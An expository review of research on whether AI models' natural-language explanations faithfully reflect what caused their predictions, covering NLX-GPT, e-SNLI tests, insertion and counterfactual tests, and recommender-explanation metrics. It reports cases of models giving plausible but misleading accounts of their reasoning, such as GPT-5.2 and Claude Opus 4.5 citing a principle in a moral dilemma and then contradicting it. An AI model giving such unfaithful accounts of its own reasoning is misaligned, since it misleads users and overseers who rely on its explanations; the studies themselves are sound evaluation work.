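The answer changes what comes after "because". NLX-GPT always picks the most likely next word. Suppose that, for a photograph of a street at dusk, it gives "yes, it is raining" a probability of 0.52 and "no" 0.48. It writes "yes because the ground is" and then "wet", because people who justified a "yes" in the training data often mentioned wet ground. If a slightly darker sky changes the answer to "no", the next word may be "dry", although the ground looks the same. The training explanations were all written for correct answers, so the network has learned to continue any answer as if it were correct.

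Sammani and colleagues point out that NLX-GPT can also explain another model's answer if a user inserts that answer after the question. The next words depend only on the image and the text so far, so if a user replaces "yes" with "no", the network writes exactly what it would have written if it had chosen "no" itself. Its explanation of its own answer is therefore no more an account of how that answer was chosen than its explanation of another model's answer is.

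The explanation usually fits the answer, but not always. In one of the published failures, NLX-GPT answered "Is it raining?" with "no because the ground is wet and the sky is grey". The picture apparently influenced the explanation more than the word "no" did. The justification is bad, but it is useful because it lets a reader see that something is wrong.

Usually the mistake is harder to notice. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) gave NLX-GPT and other systems photographs without colour. Asked for the season in one picture, NLX-GPT answered "summer" for the colour version and "fall because the trees are green and the grass is dry" for the grey one. The grey picture contained no green, so the word must have come from what the network had learned about trees. In another case, the question mentioned large yellow objects, and the explanation for a grey picture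 included a "large yellow shiny cylinder".

Sieker and colleagues then showed people the colour pictures with the systems' answers, without mentioning the grey versions. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another eighty also saw the explanations. Both groups rated how well the system recognised colours on a scale from 1 to 5. For the wrong answers that NLX-GPT had given to grey photographs from VQA-X, the average rating was 1.73 without explanations and 2.36 with them. For PJ-X, which answers and explains with separate parts, the averages were 1.71 and 2.25. The explanations made both systems seem better at recognising colour when they had received none, even though NLX-GPT produces its answer and explanation as one text.

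### Same parameters, same sequence, same causes

Arguments for unified models often move from "one model produces both" to "both have the same reasons". The designs differ in what the prediction and the sentence actually have in common:

| System | Parameters used for both | What the sentence's words receive of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| NETE | none | positive or negative |
| PETER | transformer, user and item vectors | nothing |
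| PEPLER with rating loss | user and item vectors | nothing |
| NLX-GPT | all of the decoder | the answer, as text |

As with NRT's shared factors, an answer and an explanation that share parameters can still depend on different information. Suppose NLX-GPT says "no" to "Is it raining?" because that is the usual answer to those words, whatever the picture. When it reaches "because the ground is", it uses the part of the image that shows the pavement and writes "dry". The same decoder produced both words, but the pavement had nothing to do with the answer. If the pavement were wet, such a network would still say "no" and might then mention the wet ground, which would account for the failure above. (Nobody has checked whether it does.)

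When the answer and explanation share a sequence, the network can generate the words after "because" using both the answer and the vectors it computed in earlier layers on the way to that answer. PJ-X's generator had no such access to its answering model. But as with Barratt's bird explainer, having access to this information doesn't guarantee that the network uses it.

The answer and the explanation have the same causes only if both depend on the same thing in the picture or the question, so that changing it would change both. This can happen without shared parameters. Two separately trained networks may both respond to a cardinal's red plumage, one when choosing the label and the other when writing "red body".

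To be faithful, an explanation must name the cause of the prediction as well as share it. The invented bird classifier from the beginning labels a picture "cardinal" because of a garden feeder. If a decoder then continues "cardinal because it has a" with "bright red body" because that is what people write about cardinals, the feeder has caused both the label and the sentence. Removing the feeder may change both, but the sentence still gives the wrong reason for the label.

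## 2020–2026: Testing whether sentence and label have the same cause

Even when a model produces its label and explanation with the same parameters or in the same sequence, the explanation may not name what caused the label. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the trained model's input, or compare its outputs for related inputs, and check whether the label and explanation change together. They started with text classifiers because changing a word in a sentence is much easier than changing a bird's plumage in a photograph.

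### Making a model contradict itself

Camburu and colleagues tested the e-SNLI system that generates an explanation and then predicts the label from that explanation alone. They looked for hypotheses that would make the system generate an explanation contradicting an earlier one for the same premise.

Camburu and colleagues found no contradictory explanations when they tried hypotheses by hand, so they automated the search. They trained a second network to read a premise and an explanation and write a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation. A program then wrote contradictory versions of each explanation from the original system, either by deleting a "not" or by moving the content into the sentence pattern of another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". The second network turned each version into a new hypothesis, which the researchers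 gave to the original system. The search succeeded if the system produced one of the contradictory sentences word for word.

One premise was "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair." For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the system wrote "Snowboarding is done outside" and chose "entailment". For "The guy is outside", which came from the search, it wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside" and chose "contradiction".

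From 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 contradictions, or 540 without duplicates. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of these and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic. At that rate, about 443 of the 540 contradictions would be realistic, or 4.5 for every 100 test pairs. The system can probably produce more, because the search detects only a few kinds of contradiction and requires an exact match.

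A contradiction shows that at least one explanation misreports how the model decided, or that the model decided badly at least once, but not which. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a system whose explanation for one answer is that there is a dog in the picture, and for another answer that there is no dog. If the system detected the dog only the first time, both explanations are faithful. In the snowboarding example, the false sentence led to the wrong label, because that sentence was the label network's only input, but the test doesn't reveal why the generator wrote it.

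Finding no contradictions would prove even less. A bird classifier's explanations that always mention red plumage are consistent, even if its labels depend on a garden feeder in the photo.

### Helping an observer predict the output

Hase and colleagues started from the idea that a good explanation should help an observer predict the model's output. But many explanations directly reveal that output. They estimated that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI do this, as do 85% of those in CoS-E, the dataset of commonsense questions.

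Their observer is itself a language model, T5, which they trained to predict the tested model's outputs. For each input $x_i$ with output $\hat{y}_i$ and explanation $\hat{e}_i$, the observer predicts the output from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if a prediction is correct and 0 if it isn't. An explanation leaks the output, written $k_i = 1$, if the observer is right from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score, LAS, is

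$$\mathrm{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i\mid x_i,\hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i\mid x_i]\big), \qquad \mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{LAS}_0 + \mathrm{LAS}_1)$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of explanations that don't leak and that do. Each example contributes 1 if the explanation helped, −1 if it misled the observer and 0 if it made no difference. For instance, one question asks when people buy more products, and the correct answer is "economic boom". The human explanation reads "being able to use", which happens to be one of the wrong options. The observer was right without the explanation and wrong with it, so this example contributes −1.

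Averaging the two groups separately matters because most explanations leak. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 15 points, while the other ten lower it by 10 points. The plain average gain is 12.5 points, but LAS is 2.5.

Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those from four designs, all built on T5. Scores are in percentage points.

| Source of the explanation | LAS, e-SNLI | LAS, CoS-E |
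|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 | 14.73 |
| Multi-task model, generator doesn't receive the label | −15.83 | −7.07 |
| Multi-task model, generator receives the label | 4.34 | −1.31 |
| Explanation first, then label | 0.55 | 3.76 |
| One explanation per possible label, then choice | 6.74 | 10.32 |

On both datasets, each design that gives the generator a label does better than its counterpart that doesn't. These differences don't show up in the BLEU scores on e-SNLI, which range only from 19.4 to 20.9. The last design scores about as well as people, though its margin of error on e-SNLI is 4.5 points.

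To check the automatic observer, three of the researchers did its task themselves on 600 examples. Their scores agreed with the observer's only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.29. Crowd workers also rated the explanations, but their ratings were only weakly related to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

A high LAS shows that explanations contain useful information about the outputs, but not that they name what caused them, because the observer predicts the output for the same input the explanation describes. "Because it has a bright red body" can help an observer guess that a classifier chose "cardinal", even if the classifier responded to a bird feeder in the image.

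### Adding noise and hiding words

Wiegreffe and colleagues asked whether the label and the explanation respond similarly to changes in the input. They used a version of T5 that writes both as one text, and tested it on e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E.

In one test, they added random noise to the vectors of the input words and gradually increased its variance. One question asked what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. Without noise, the model answered "have fun". At a variance of 10, it gave the same answer, with the explanation "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20, it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". At 25, most of the output was quotation marks.

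Wiegreffe and colleagues measured an explanation's quality by how much it helped a separate model choose the correct answer. On the version of CoS-E with three answer options, the tested model's accuracy fell most sharply between noise variances of 15 and 20, and the quality of its explanations was lowest at 20. The other datasets led to similar conclusions. This test would detect a model that kept writing good explanations while its labels became inaccurate. But strong noise can ruin everything a model writes, so two unrelated mechanisms might also fail at about the same noise level.

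The other test is more specific. It uses gradients to estimate how much each input word matters to the label:

$$a_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i}\, l \rVert_1$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of word $i$, $l$ is the model's score for the label it chose, and $a_i$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Wiegreffe and colleagues repeated the calculation for the words of the explanation. They then hid the 10%, 20% or 30% of input words that mattered most to one output, retrained the model on the incomplete inputs, and measured the other output. If "friends" matters most to the answer "have fun", for example, hiding it should also make the explanation worse.

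On all three datasets, hiding the words that mattered to the label damaged the explanations more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered to the explanation also made the labels less accurate. Wu and Mooney had used a similar comparison to train their VQA system, but with objects in a photograph instead of words.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both tests as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. If the label and the explanation depended on different words, the explanation could hardly be faithful. But a model that has learned to treat "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction could still pass, because the same word can produce both the label and an explanation that doesn't mention this shortcut.

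### Inserting a word that changes the label

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into an input until the prediction changed, then checked whether the new explanation included any of the inserted words.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model labeled the pair "neutral" and gave the explanation "Not all men are tall." Adding one word to the hypothesis, to make it "A tall person in a blue suit", switched the label to "contradiction". That label is right because the suit is black, but the model's new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the color.

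A trained editor network suggested insertions that might change the label. It tried four candidates in each of four positions, and a simpler method tried as many random adjectives and adverbs. The table combines the results of both methods and gives the range across four designs like those of Hase and colleagues. In ComVE, a model must pick which of two sentences contradicts common sense.

| Dataset | Some insertion changed the prediction | Of these, the explanation left it out | Share of all test examples |
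|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The methods tried up to 32 insertions per example, and more attempts would have found more failures, so the rates in the last column don't show how many ordinary explanations are unfaithful. They are more useful for comparing designs. No design was consistently more faithful, and the highest failure rate, 59% on CoS-E, came from a design that explains first. Explaining first therefore doesn't ensure that an explanation mentions what affected the label, at least when the label network also reads the original input, as it did here.

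A failure shows that the explanation omitted something that changed the prediction. The explanation may still mention another factor that also mattered, because a short sentence can't list everything. The inserted word may also work indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to other words. Atanasova and colleagues assume this is rare and that an explanation should mention the insertion anyway.

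They also tested whether the reasons in an explanation are enough to produce the same label. For one pair, the model chose "neutral" and wrote "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." A program turned the two halves of this explanation into a new premise, "People are talking", and a new hypothesis, "They are having a chat". Given this new pair, the model chose "entailment" and wrote that the two mean the same. The label changed for 8% to 10% of all e-SNLI examples, although the program could construct a new input for fewer than half of the examples. On ComVE, the label changed for 23% to 40%.

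### When the answer and the explanation agree

Some evaluations don't change the input and only check whether the explanation fits the answer. In 2023, Xue, Qian and Xu did this in *Variational Causal Inference Network for Explanatory Visual Question Answering* for REX, a system that answers questions about images and explains its reasoning. In one case REX answered "microwave", but its explanation identified the object as a phone. Their consistency score is the share of explanations that contain the predicted answer. REX scored 74.69%, so about a quarter of its explanations didn't contain its answer.

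Xue and colleagues attribute this to REX predicting the answer and the explanation separately from the same features. In their system, VCIN, the answer depends partly on the explanation. When they changed "glasses" to "shirt" in one explanation and also changed the image region it referred to, the answer changed to "shirt" as well.

| System | Can the explanation affect the answer? | Consistency |
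|---|---|---|
| REX with VisualBERT | no | 74.69% |
| REX with LXMERT | no | 84.90% |
| VCIN without the link | no | 87.05% |
| VCIN | yes | 93.44% |

Replacing VisualBERT with LXMERT, another pretrained network that processes the image and the question, raised REX's score by ten points, although the explanation still couldn't affect the answer. VCIN, which also uses LXMERT, reached 87% even without the link between explanation and answer. Most of the agreement between the two therefore doesn't depend on the answer using the explanation.

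An explanation can also agree with the answer without being faithful to what caused it. If a system guesses "microwave" for any object on a kitchen counter and then writes a sentence about a microwave, the sentence matches the answer even though the counter prompted the guess. A mismatch is still a useful warning, because a sentence about a phone can't be the right explanation for the answer "microwave".

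### Inserting words for 75 language models

Researchers still use the insertion test on large language models, which can explain their answers without training on human explanations. For example, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a GPT model to write 20 insertions for each input.

A model can pass this test by repeating its whole input as the explanation, since the explanation will then contain every inserted word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore also counted how often explanations mention insertions that made no difference to the prediction. They tested 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, on e-SNLI, ComVE and a dataset of commonsense questions. For each dataset they made 20,000 insertions, after discarding the 95% of candidates that sounded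 least natural.

In one example, a teacher in a museum warns her students about their behaviour, and the hypothesis is that she wants her class to enjoy a field trip. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model classified the pair as "neutral" with complete confidence. Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed its answer to "contradiction", with a probability of 97.2%, and its explanation mentioned the word. In another example, a man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Changing "building" to "greyish building" changed the model's answer from "neutral", with a probability of 99.8%, to "entailment", with a probability of 93.8%. Few people would have guessed that "greyish" mattered, but the explanation mentioned only that the man was sweeping the ground.

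One of their measures is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts, whether the insertion changed the label and whether the explanation mentions it:

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of label-changing insertions that the explanations mention and omit, and let $c$ and $d$ be the same counts for the other insertions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 insertions change the label. Short explanations mention 8 of these 20 and 49 of the other 980, while long explanations mention 16 and 392. The correlation between changing the label and being mentioned is 0.21 for the short explanations and 0.11 for the long ones, even though the long ones omit only 4 of the 20 label-changing insertions and the short ones omit 12. Label changes are this rare in real data too, since only 1.4% of insertions on ComVE changed the Qwen model's prediction.

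To avoid favouring short explanations, Siegel and colleagues asked each model for explanations of different lengths. For each length, they plotted the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, then measured the area under the outline of these points. The area is 0.5 if the explanations don't distinguish between the two kinds of words, and 1 if they distinguish them perfectly. In the invented example, the two lengths together give 0.76. Repeating the whole input doesn't raise the score, because it mentions all the words of both kinds.

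Larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, and scores rose with task accuracy. Siegel and colleagues warn that this result may not hold where people would reject a model's real reasons. On commonsense questions, an accurate model's real reasons are likely to be ones that people would accept, so a plausible explanation will often be faithful as well.

### Predicting a model's answer to a similar case

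Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, returned to the idea of an observer, but had the observer predict the model's answer to a different input. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five other language models served as observers and made their predictions with and without the model's explanation. For example, a model might read a patient's description, decide whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its decision. The observers would then predict its decision about a similar patient. An explanation that the patient's age was decisive should help them if the second patient is much older.

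The similar cases are real records that differ from the original in at most two features, so the observers don't have to deal with strange sentences about greyish buildings. The seven datasets cover topics such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and provide 7,000 pairs of cases. The score is the share of the possible improvement that explanations achieve:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{with} - \mathrm{Acc}_{without}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{without}}$$

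If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. Scores were highest on diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6.0%. Even perfect explanations couldn't score 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues put the limit at 77.8% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 35.6%.

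Some explanations sounded reasonable but were misleading. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a "principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men, contradicting that principle. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. They also gave the observers explanations written by a different family's model that had chosen the same answer. The last two columns compare the scores, averaged over three models per family.

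| Family | Highly misleading, smaller model | Highly misleading, larger model | NSG, own explanation | NSG, other model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 15.1% (0.6B) | 7.4% (32B) | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 12.9% (1B) | 6.2% (27B) | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 8.4% (nano) | 7.7% (5.2) | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 8.8% (Haiku) | 6.4% (Opus) | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 5.8% (Flash) | 7.8% (Pro) | 32.9% | 30.2% |

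Model size helped less consistently than it had in the insertion test. Scores rose steadily with size in the Qwen family and tended to rise in the Gemma family, but the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves poorly and that size stops mattering beyond a modest level of ability.

In every family, a model's own explanations were more useful than another model's. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage is small. Another model's explanation, written without access to the first model's workings, provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of it comes from reasons that any capable model could have given. Even the remaining advantage might not require introspection. If a model has learned to rate cholesterol as more important than age,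 this will influence both its explanation and its next decision, whether or not it caused the decision being explained.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), by Hong and Roth, found that a model's explanations helped both human participants and language models predict how it would answer altered questions. Without explanations, both tended to predict that the model would repeat its first answer. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the questions.

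*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) describes an automatic test for models that answer questions about images. The method picks out the visible things that a model's explanation cites, changes them with an image generator, and reruns the question. If a model's explanation for answering that it is raining cites people's umbrellas, the method could remove the umbrellas. A language model then helps to score whether the answer and the explanation changed as they should. Tests on 120 questions and several models found substantial gaps in faithfulness. An unchanged answer isn't always a failure, though, because wet ground might be enough to support the same answer without the umbrellas.

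### Do these tests measure only self-consistency?

The main objection, raised in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023), is that many of these tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together. The insertion test, for instance, compares two outputs, the changed label and the words of the explanation. Faithfulness is harder to test because researchers usually don't know how the model reached its decision.

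Suppose one bird classifier responds to red plumage and another to garden feeders. If every cardinal in the test photographs sits at a feeder and no other bird does, both give the same labels. If both also write "because it has a bright red body", comparing their outputs cannot show which explanation is faithful.

One reply is to choose better inputs, such as a photograph of a cardinal in a tree, which would distinguish the two classifiers. Inserting a word or removing a feeder also tests the model itself, and a changed label is direct evidence that the edit had an effect. Such evidence can refute an explanation, but it doesn't show what happened inside the network.

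Parcalabescu and Frank saw an advantage in tests that use the model's probabilities and not just its final answers. Siegel and colleagues checked how much this matters by computing their correlation with and without probabilities. The version without them accounted for 92% of the variation in the version with them. This makes the test easier to use on models whose probabilities aren't available, but it doesn't answer the broader objection, since probabilities are outputs too.

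Mayne and colleagues in effect accept the focus on behaviour, because they consider an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This standard is practical for users but weaker than requiring an explanation to describe the decision process. An explanation from an unrelated model can meet it almost as well as the model's own.

Some tests are especially close to self-consistency checks. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), a model answers a question from an explanation, edits the explanation as little as possible to produce a different answer, and then answers again. If the answer changes as intended, the model correctly predicted how the edit would affect its answer, but this doesn't show what caused its original answer.

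*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further, arguing that existing faithfulness tests don't suit language models. Many tests assume that similar inputs should lead to similar reasoning, but small changes in wording can have large effects on these models. Asking for an explanation can also make their answers less accurate, so the test may alter the behaviour it is meant to measure. The paper also questions whether models can report their own reasoning, because they generate explanations by the same process as answers, without separate information about how that process works.

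Researchers can avoid part of this problem by looking inside the network, as Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek did when they built explanations from descriptions of their image classifier's neurons. But when a language model writes "because of the patient's age", researchers can't tell from the sentence which of the model's billions of parameters to examine.

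## 2022–2026: Testing recommendation explanations

An insertion test needs an input that researchers can edit. NRT and PETER take only a user and an item as input, both represented by learned numbers, so there are no words to add or remove. Researchers therefore tested these systems by examining the generated texts, mostly comparing them with the customer's own review of the product.

In 2022, Xie and colleagues tested explanations from Att2Seq, NRT, PETER and PEPLER, using hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, restaurant reviews from Yelp, and film and TV reviews from Amazon. They generated 10,000 explanations for each system on each dataset. They wanted measures that work better than word overlap on their example, in which a guest praises a hotel's "great service" and the system praises its "great cookies". Some of their measures assess faithfulness, and others assess what they call semantic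 coherence, or how well the text captures the customer's real interest in the product.

### Perplexity, ranking and agreement with the rating

Xie and colleagues consider it infeasible to measure faithfulness directly, so they look for signs of unfaithful behaviour. Two of their three tests use perplexity, which is low for a text that a model considers likely and high for one it considers unlikely. For a text of $n$ words about user $u$ and item $i$, it is

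$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1},u,i)\Big)$$

If the model gives every word a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, and at a probability of 0.1 it is 10.

The sentiment test uses real four- and five-star reviews. A separate language model rewrites each review as a negative one, so praise for the service might become "I hate this hotel because it has terrible service". The recommender passes if it gives the original review a lower perplexity than the rewritten one. Random choice would pass 50% of the time.

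In the ranking test, the recommender has to pick out the true review from among 100 others. These come from random customers, but a program replaces their topic word with that of the true review. If the guest wrote about service, "the pool was freezing" becomes "the service was freezing". The recommender ranks all 101 texts by perplexity, and the score is the average of 1 divided by the true review's rank. First place counts as 1, second place as 0.5 and tenth place as 0.1. A random order would score

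$$\frac{1}{101}\sum_{r=1}^{101}\frac{1}{r} \approx 0.051$$

or about 5%.

The third test checks whether the text fits the predicted rating. Xie and colleagues trained a separate model, based on BERT, to estimate a customer's rating from the review text alone. They applied it to the generated texts and computed the average squared difference between its estimates and the recommender's predicted ratings. If the recommender predicts 4.5 stars and the text reads like a 3.5-star review, the squared difference is 1. They report no chance level. The test can't detect the error with the cookies, because both sentences read like five-star reviews.

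The entailment test can detect that error. It uses a pretrained model for natural language inference, the task behind e-SNLI, to check whether the generated text entails the true review. Liking the cookies doesn't entail liking the service, so the explanation fails the test.

The table gives the results for hotels, restaurants and films, in that order. All columns except the rating error are percentages.

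| System | Sentiment test (chance: 50) | Ranking test (chance: about 5) | Rating error | Text entails true review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2Seq | 43.5 / 47.9 / 14.6 | 19.2 / 23.5 / 23.5 | – | 2.7 / 5.6 / 6.6 |
| NRT | 43.0 / 55.8 / 55.8 | 18.2 / 22.6 / 15.1 | 0.84 / 1.18 / 1.39 | 1.5 / 1.4 / 3.2 |
| PETER | 47.3 / 49.4 / 60.3 | 22.0 / 26.3 / 18.1 | 0.84 / 1.18 / 1.39 | 3.5 / 7.9 / 8.2 |
| PEPLER | 63.3 / 21.0 / 70.0 | 16.3 / 7.3 / 16.6 | 0.84 / 1.18 / 1.39 | 3.4 / 4.6 / 4.4 |
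| PETER with true topic word | 52.0 / 55.7 / 19.1 | 20.2 / 27.9 / 27.9 | 0.76 / 1.18 / 1.39 | 24.2 / 24.3 / 27.7 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the texts generally match the predicted ratings, but that this connection is brittle, because the results of the sentiment test were near random. PEPLER did best on that test for films and hotels, although its ratings were much less accurate than those of NRT and PETER. Xie and colleagues take this as a warning that a powerful language model can give a false sense of explainability.

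### What these tests can and can't show

Xie and colleagues apply the sentiment test to customers' reviews rather than to the sentences the recommenders wrote, although they justify it by arguing that a system should assign a higher probability to its own explanation than to the opposite one. A recommender could therefore fail because it assigns odd probabilities to human writing, even if its own sentence explains its rating well.

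Some scores are also too low to be random. Att2Seq assigned lower perplexity to the negative version of film reviews in 85% of cases, and PEPLER did so for 79% of restaurant reviews. Something other than sentiment probably made the rewritten reviews more likely. For example, the rewriting model may have replaced unusual words with common ones, which would lower perplexity regardless of sentiment.

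Att2Seq doesn't predict ratings in this comparison, so its texts can't be faithful to a prediction. It still receives scores on the sentiment and ranking tests, and its ranking scores are about as good as PETER's. Those two tests therefore measure how well a system models review text, which may have little to do with how it computes a rating.

The ranking results are also hard to interpret. Nearly all of them are well above chance, and a system would score 20% if it always ranked the true review fifth out of 101. Xie and colleagues still call the performance poor and conclude that the systems fail to connect reviews robustly with items. The connection could be even weaker than the scores indicate, because a sentence such as "the service was freezing" is unlikely for any hotel, and a system can rank it below the true review without having learned anything about the particular hotel.

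The rating errors in the table are very unlikely to be correct, because NRT, PETER and PEPLER have identical errors on each dataset, to two decimal places. The three systems wrote different texts, and PEPLER's predicted ratings had an RMSE of 1.25 to 1.71, compared with 0.79 to 1.01 for the other two. If each error was calculated from a system's own texts and ratings, the errors should differ. There may be a mistake in the calculation or in the table. Even if the numbers are correct, an error of 1.39 corresponds to a typical gap of 1.2 stars, which is large on a five-point scale.

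Agreement between text and rating is also easy to achieve when most customers are satisfied. In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) report that the TripAdvisor data contains 14.7 positive and 3.1 neutral reviews for every negative one. They criticise an earlier measure under which a text passes if its sentiment is within one star of the true rating. A system that wrote the same four-star praise for every hotel would pass about 95% of the time. They also plotted the sentiment of generated texts against predicted ratings and found that, for most earlier systems, including PETER and PEPLER, the two did not match across the full range.

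The last row of the table shows a version of PETER that receives a topic word from the true review. If the guest wrote about service, the system is told to write about service. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this is an unfair advantage and use the version only as an upper bound. The one word raises the entailment score from 3.5–8.2% to 24–28%, which shows that the ordinary systems fall short in large part because they don't know which topic the customer will choose. NETE had a similar problem, since its BLEU-4 score fell sharply when it had to predict the feature.

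The low entailment scores are the most solid result, because they concern the generated texts and don't depend on perplexity. Without the topic word, the text entailed the true review in only 1.4% to 8.2% of cases. But the test measures how much of the review the text covers more than whether the text is true. If the guest wrote about great service and a quiet room, "the service was great" fails, although it is correct. If the guest mentioned only the service, "great service and great cookies" passes, even if the hotel has never served cookies.

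None of these tests changes anything that the rating depends on, so they provide little evidence about whether the explanations faithfully reflect what caused the rating. They do show that a reader shouldn't take the details literally. Xie and colleagues recommend treating an explanation that mentions "bbq pork ribs" as a sign that the user may like smokehouse food, rather than as a statement about the ribs.

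### Counting the statements that a review supports

The entailment test mixes how much of an explanation the review supports with how much of the review the explanation covers. In December 2025, Kabongo and Guigue published a separate measure for each.

They first used Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, to split each review into atomic statements. Each statement gives one opinion about one topic, from a list of ten topics per product category, and is labeled positive, negative or neutral. In the sweater review, the customer also says that the sweater was a gift for a sister and that they have bought the brand for years. The extraction leaves out these remarks because they don't explain what the customer thinks of the sweater.

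A fixed template then joins the statements into a paragraph. It introduces the positive ones with "The user would appreciate this product because" and continues with the complaints and the neutral remarks. This paragraph replaces the raw review as the reference text. A review yields 4.4 to 5.5 statements on average, depending on the category.

Let $e$ be the reference paragraph with statements $s_1$ to $s_m$, and $e'$ the generated explanation with statements $s'_1$ to $s'_n$. A second language model provides the function $f$, which scores whether a text supports a statement. Precision and recall are

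$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(s'_k, e), \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m} f(s_l, e')$$

The sweater's reference paragraph contains three statements: the design is cute, the material feels cheap and the size is accurate. Suppose a system writes that the design is cute, the material is luxurious, the pockets are deep and the sweater is warm. If $f$ is 1 for support and 0 otherwise, only the first of these four statements counts, so precision is 1/4. The explanation covers one of the three reference statements, so recall is 1/3. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.29.

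Precision treats the three unsupported statements alike. "Luxurious material" contradicts the review, while the pockets and the warmth are things the customer didn't mention.

Kabongo and Guigue applied these measures to toys, clothing, beauty products, sports equipment and mobile phones, with 22,000 to 43,000 test cases per category. They tested the same four systems as Xie and colleagues, plus CER, a version of PETER designed to align explanations with ratings, and XRec, which uses Llama 2. The table gives precision and recall in percent.

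| System | Toys | Clothing | Beauty | Sports | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRT | 4.4 / 6.7 | 21.0 / 10.4 | 12.2 / 4.4 | 12.9 / 0.3 | 11.1 / 0.4 |
| Att2Seq | 23.3 / 18.9 | 27.3 / 22.1 | 26.2 / 21.9 | 26.1 / 20.5 | 28.2 / 23.9 |
| PETER | 18.5 / 13.9 | 24.4 / 13.1 | 23.0 / 15.0 | 24.1 / 12.0 | 22.4 / 14.1 |
| CER | 19.1 / 15.6 | 22.4 / 13.5 | 23.1 / 16.8 | 23.4 / 11.8 | 26.0 / 15.3 |
| PEPLER | 15.7 / 12.5 | 24.3 / 20.8 | 19.6 / 15.1 | 25.6 / 14.5 | 21.5 / 15.6 |
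| XRec | 23.0 / 19.1 | 29.6 / 27.9 | 27.7 / 29.9 | 32.9 / 19.9 | 32.3 / 29.0 |

Mean precision ranges from 4.38% to 32.88%, so even in the best case the customer's review supports only about a third of what the system writes. Precision varies widely between individual explanations, with a standard deviation of 33.89 percentage points in XRec's best result, for sports equipment.

Att2Seq, the recurrent network from 2017, comes first or second in every comparison. It beats PETER, CER and PEPLER in all five categories on both measures, and only XRec, which uses a far larger language model, does better overall. PETER and PEPLER are still better than the recurrent networks at their original task, which is writing texts that are close to real reviews.

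Kabongo and Guigue trained each system with the settings that its own paper recommended, which researchers had chosen for shorter texts. Att2Seq may have worked better than the other systems when the texts became longer. In its original form, Att2Seq also receives the customer's real rating. Kabongo and Guigue don't specify whether it did here, but if so, the rating helped indicate whether the customer would praise or complain. It is therefore too early to conclude that five years of transformers made explanations worse.

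### A second judge changes the ranking

Kabongo and Guigue repeated the evaluation with a natural language inference model. The model compares statements in pairs, and each generated statement's score is the entailment probability of its best match in the reference. By this measure, precision ranges from 4.66% to 24.80%. The explanations therefore match the reviews poorly under both kinds of evaluation.

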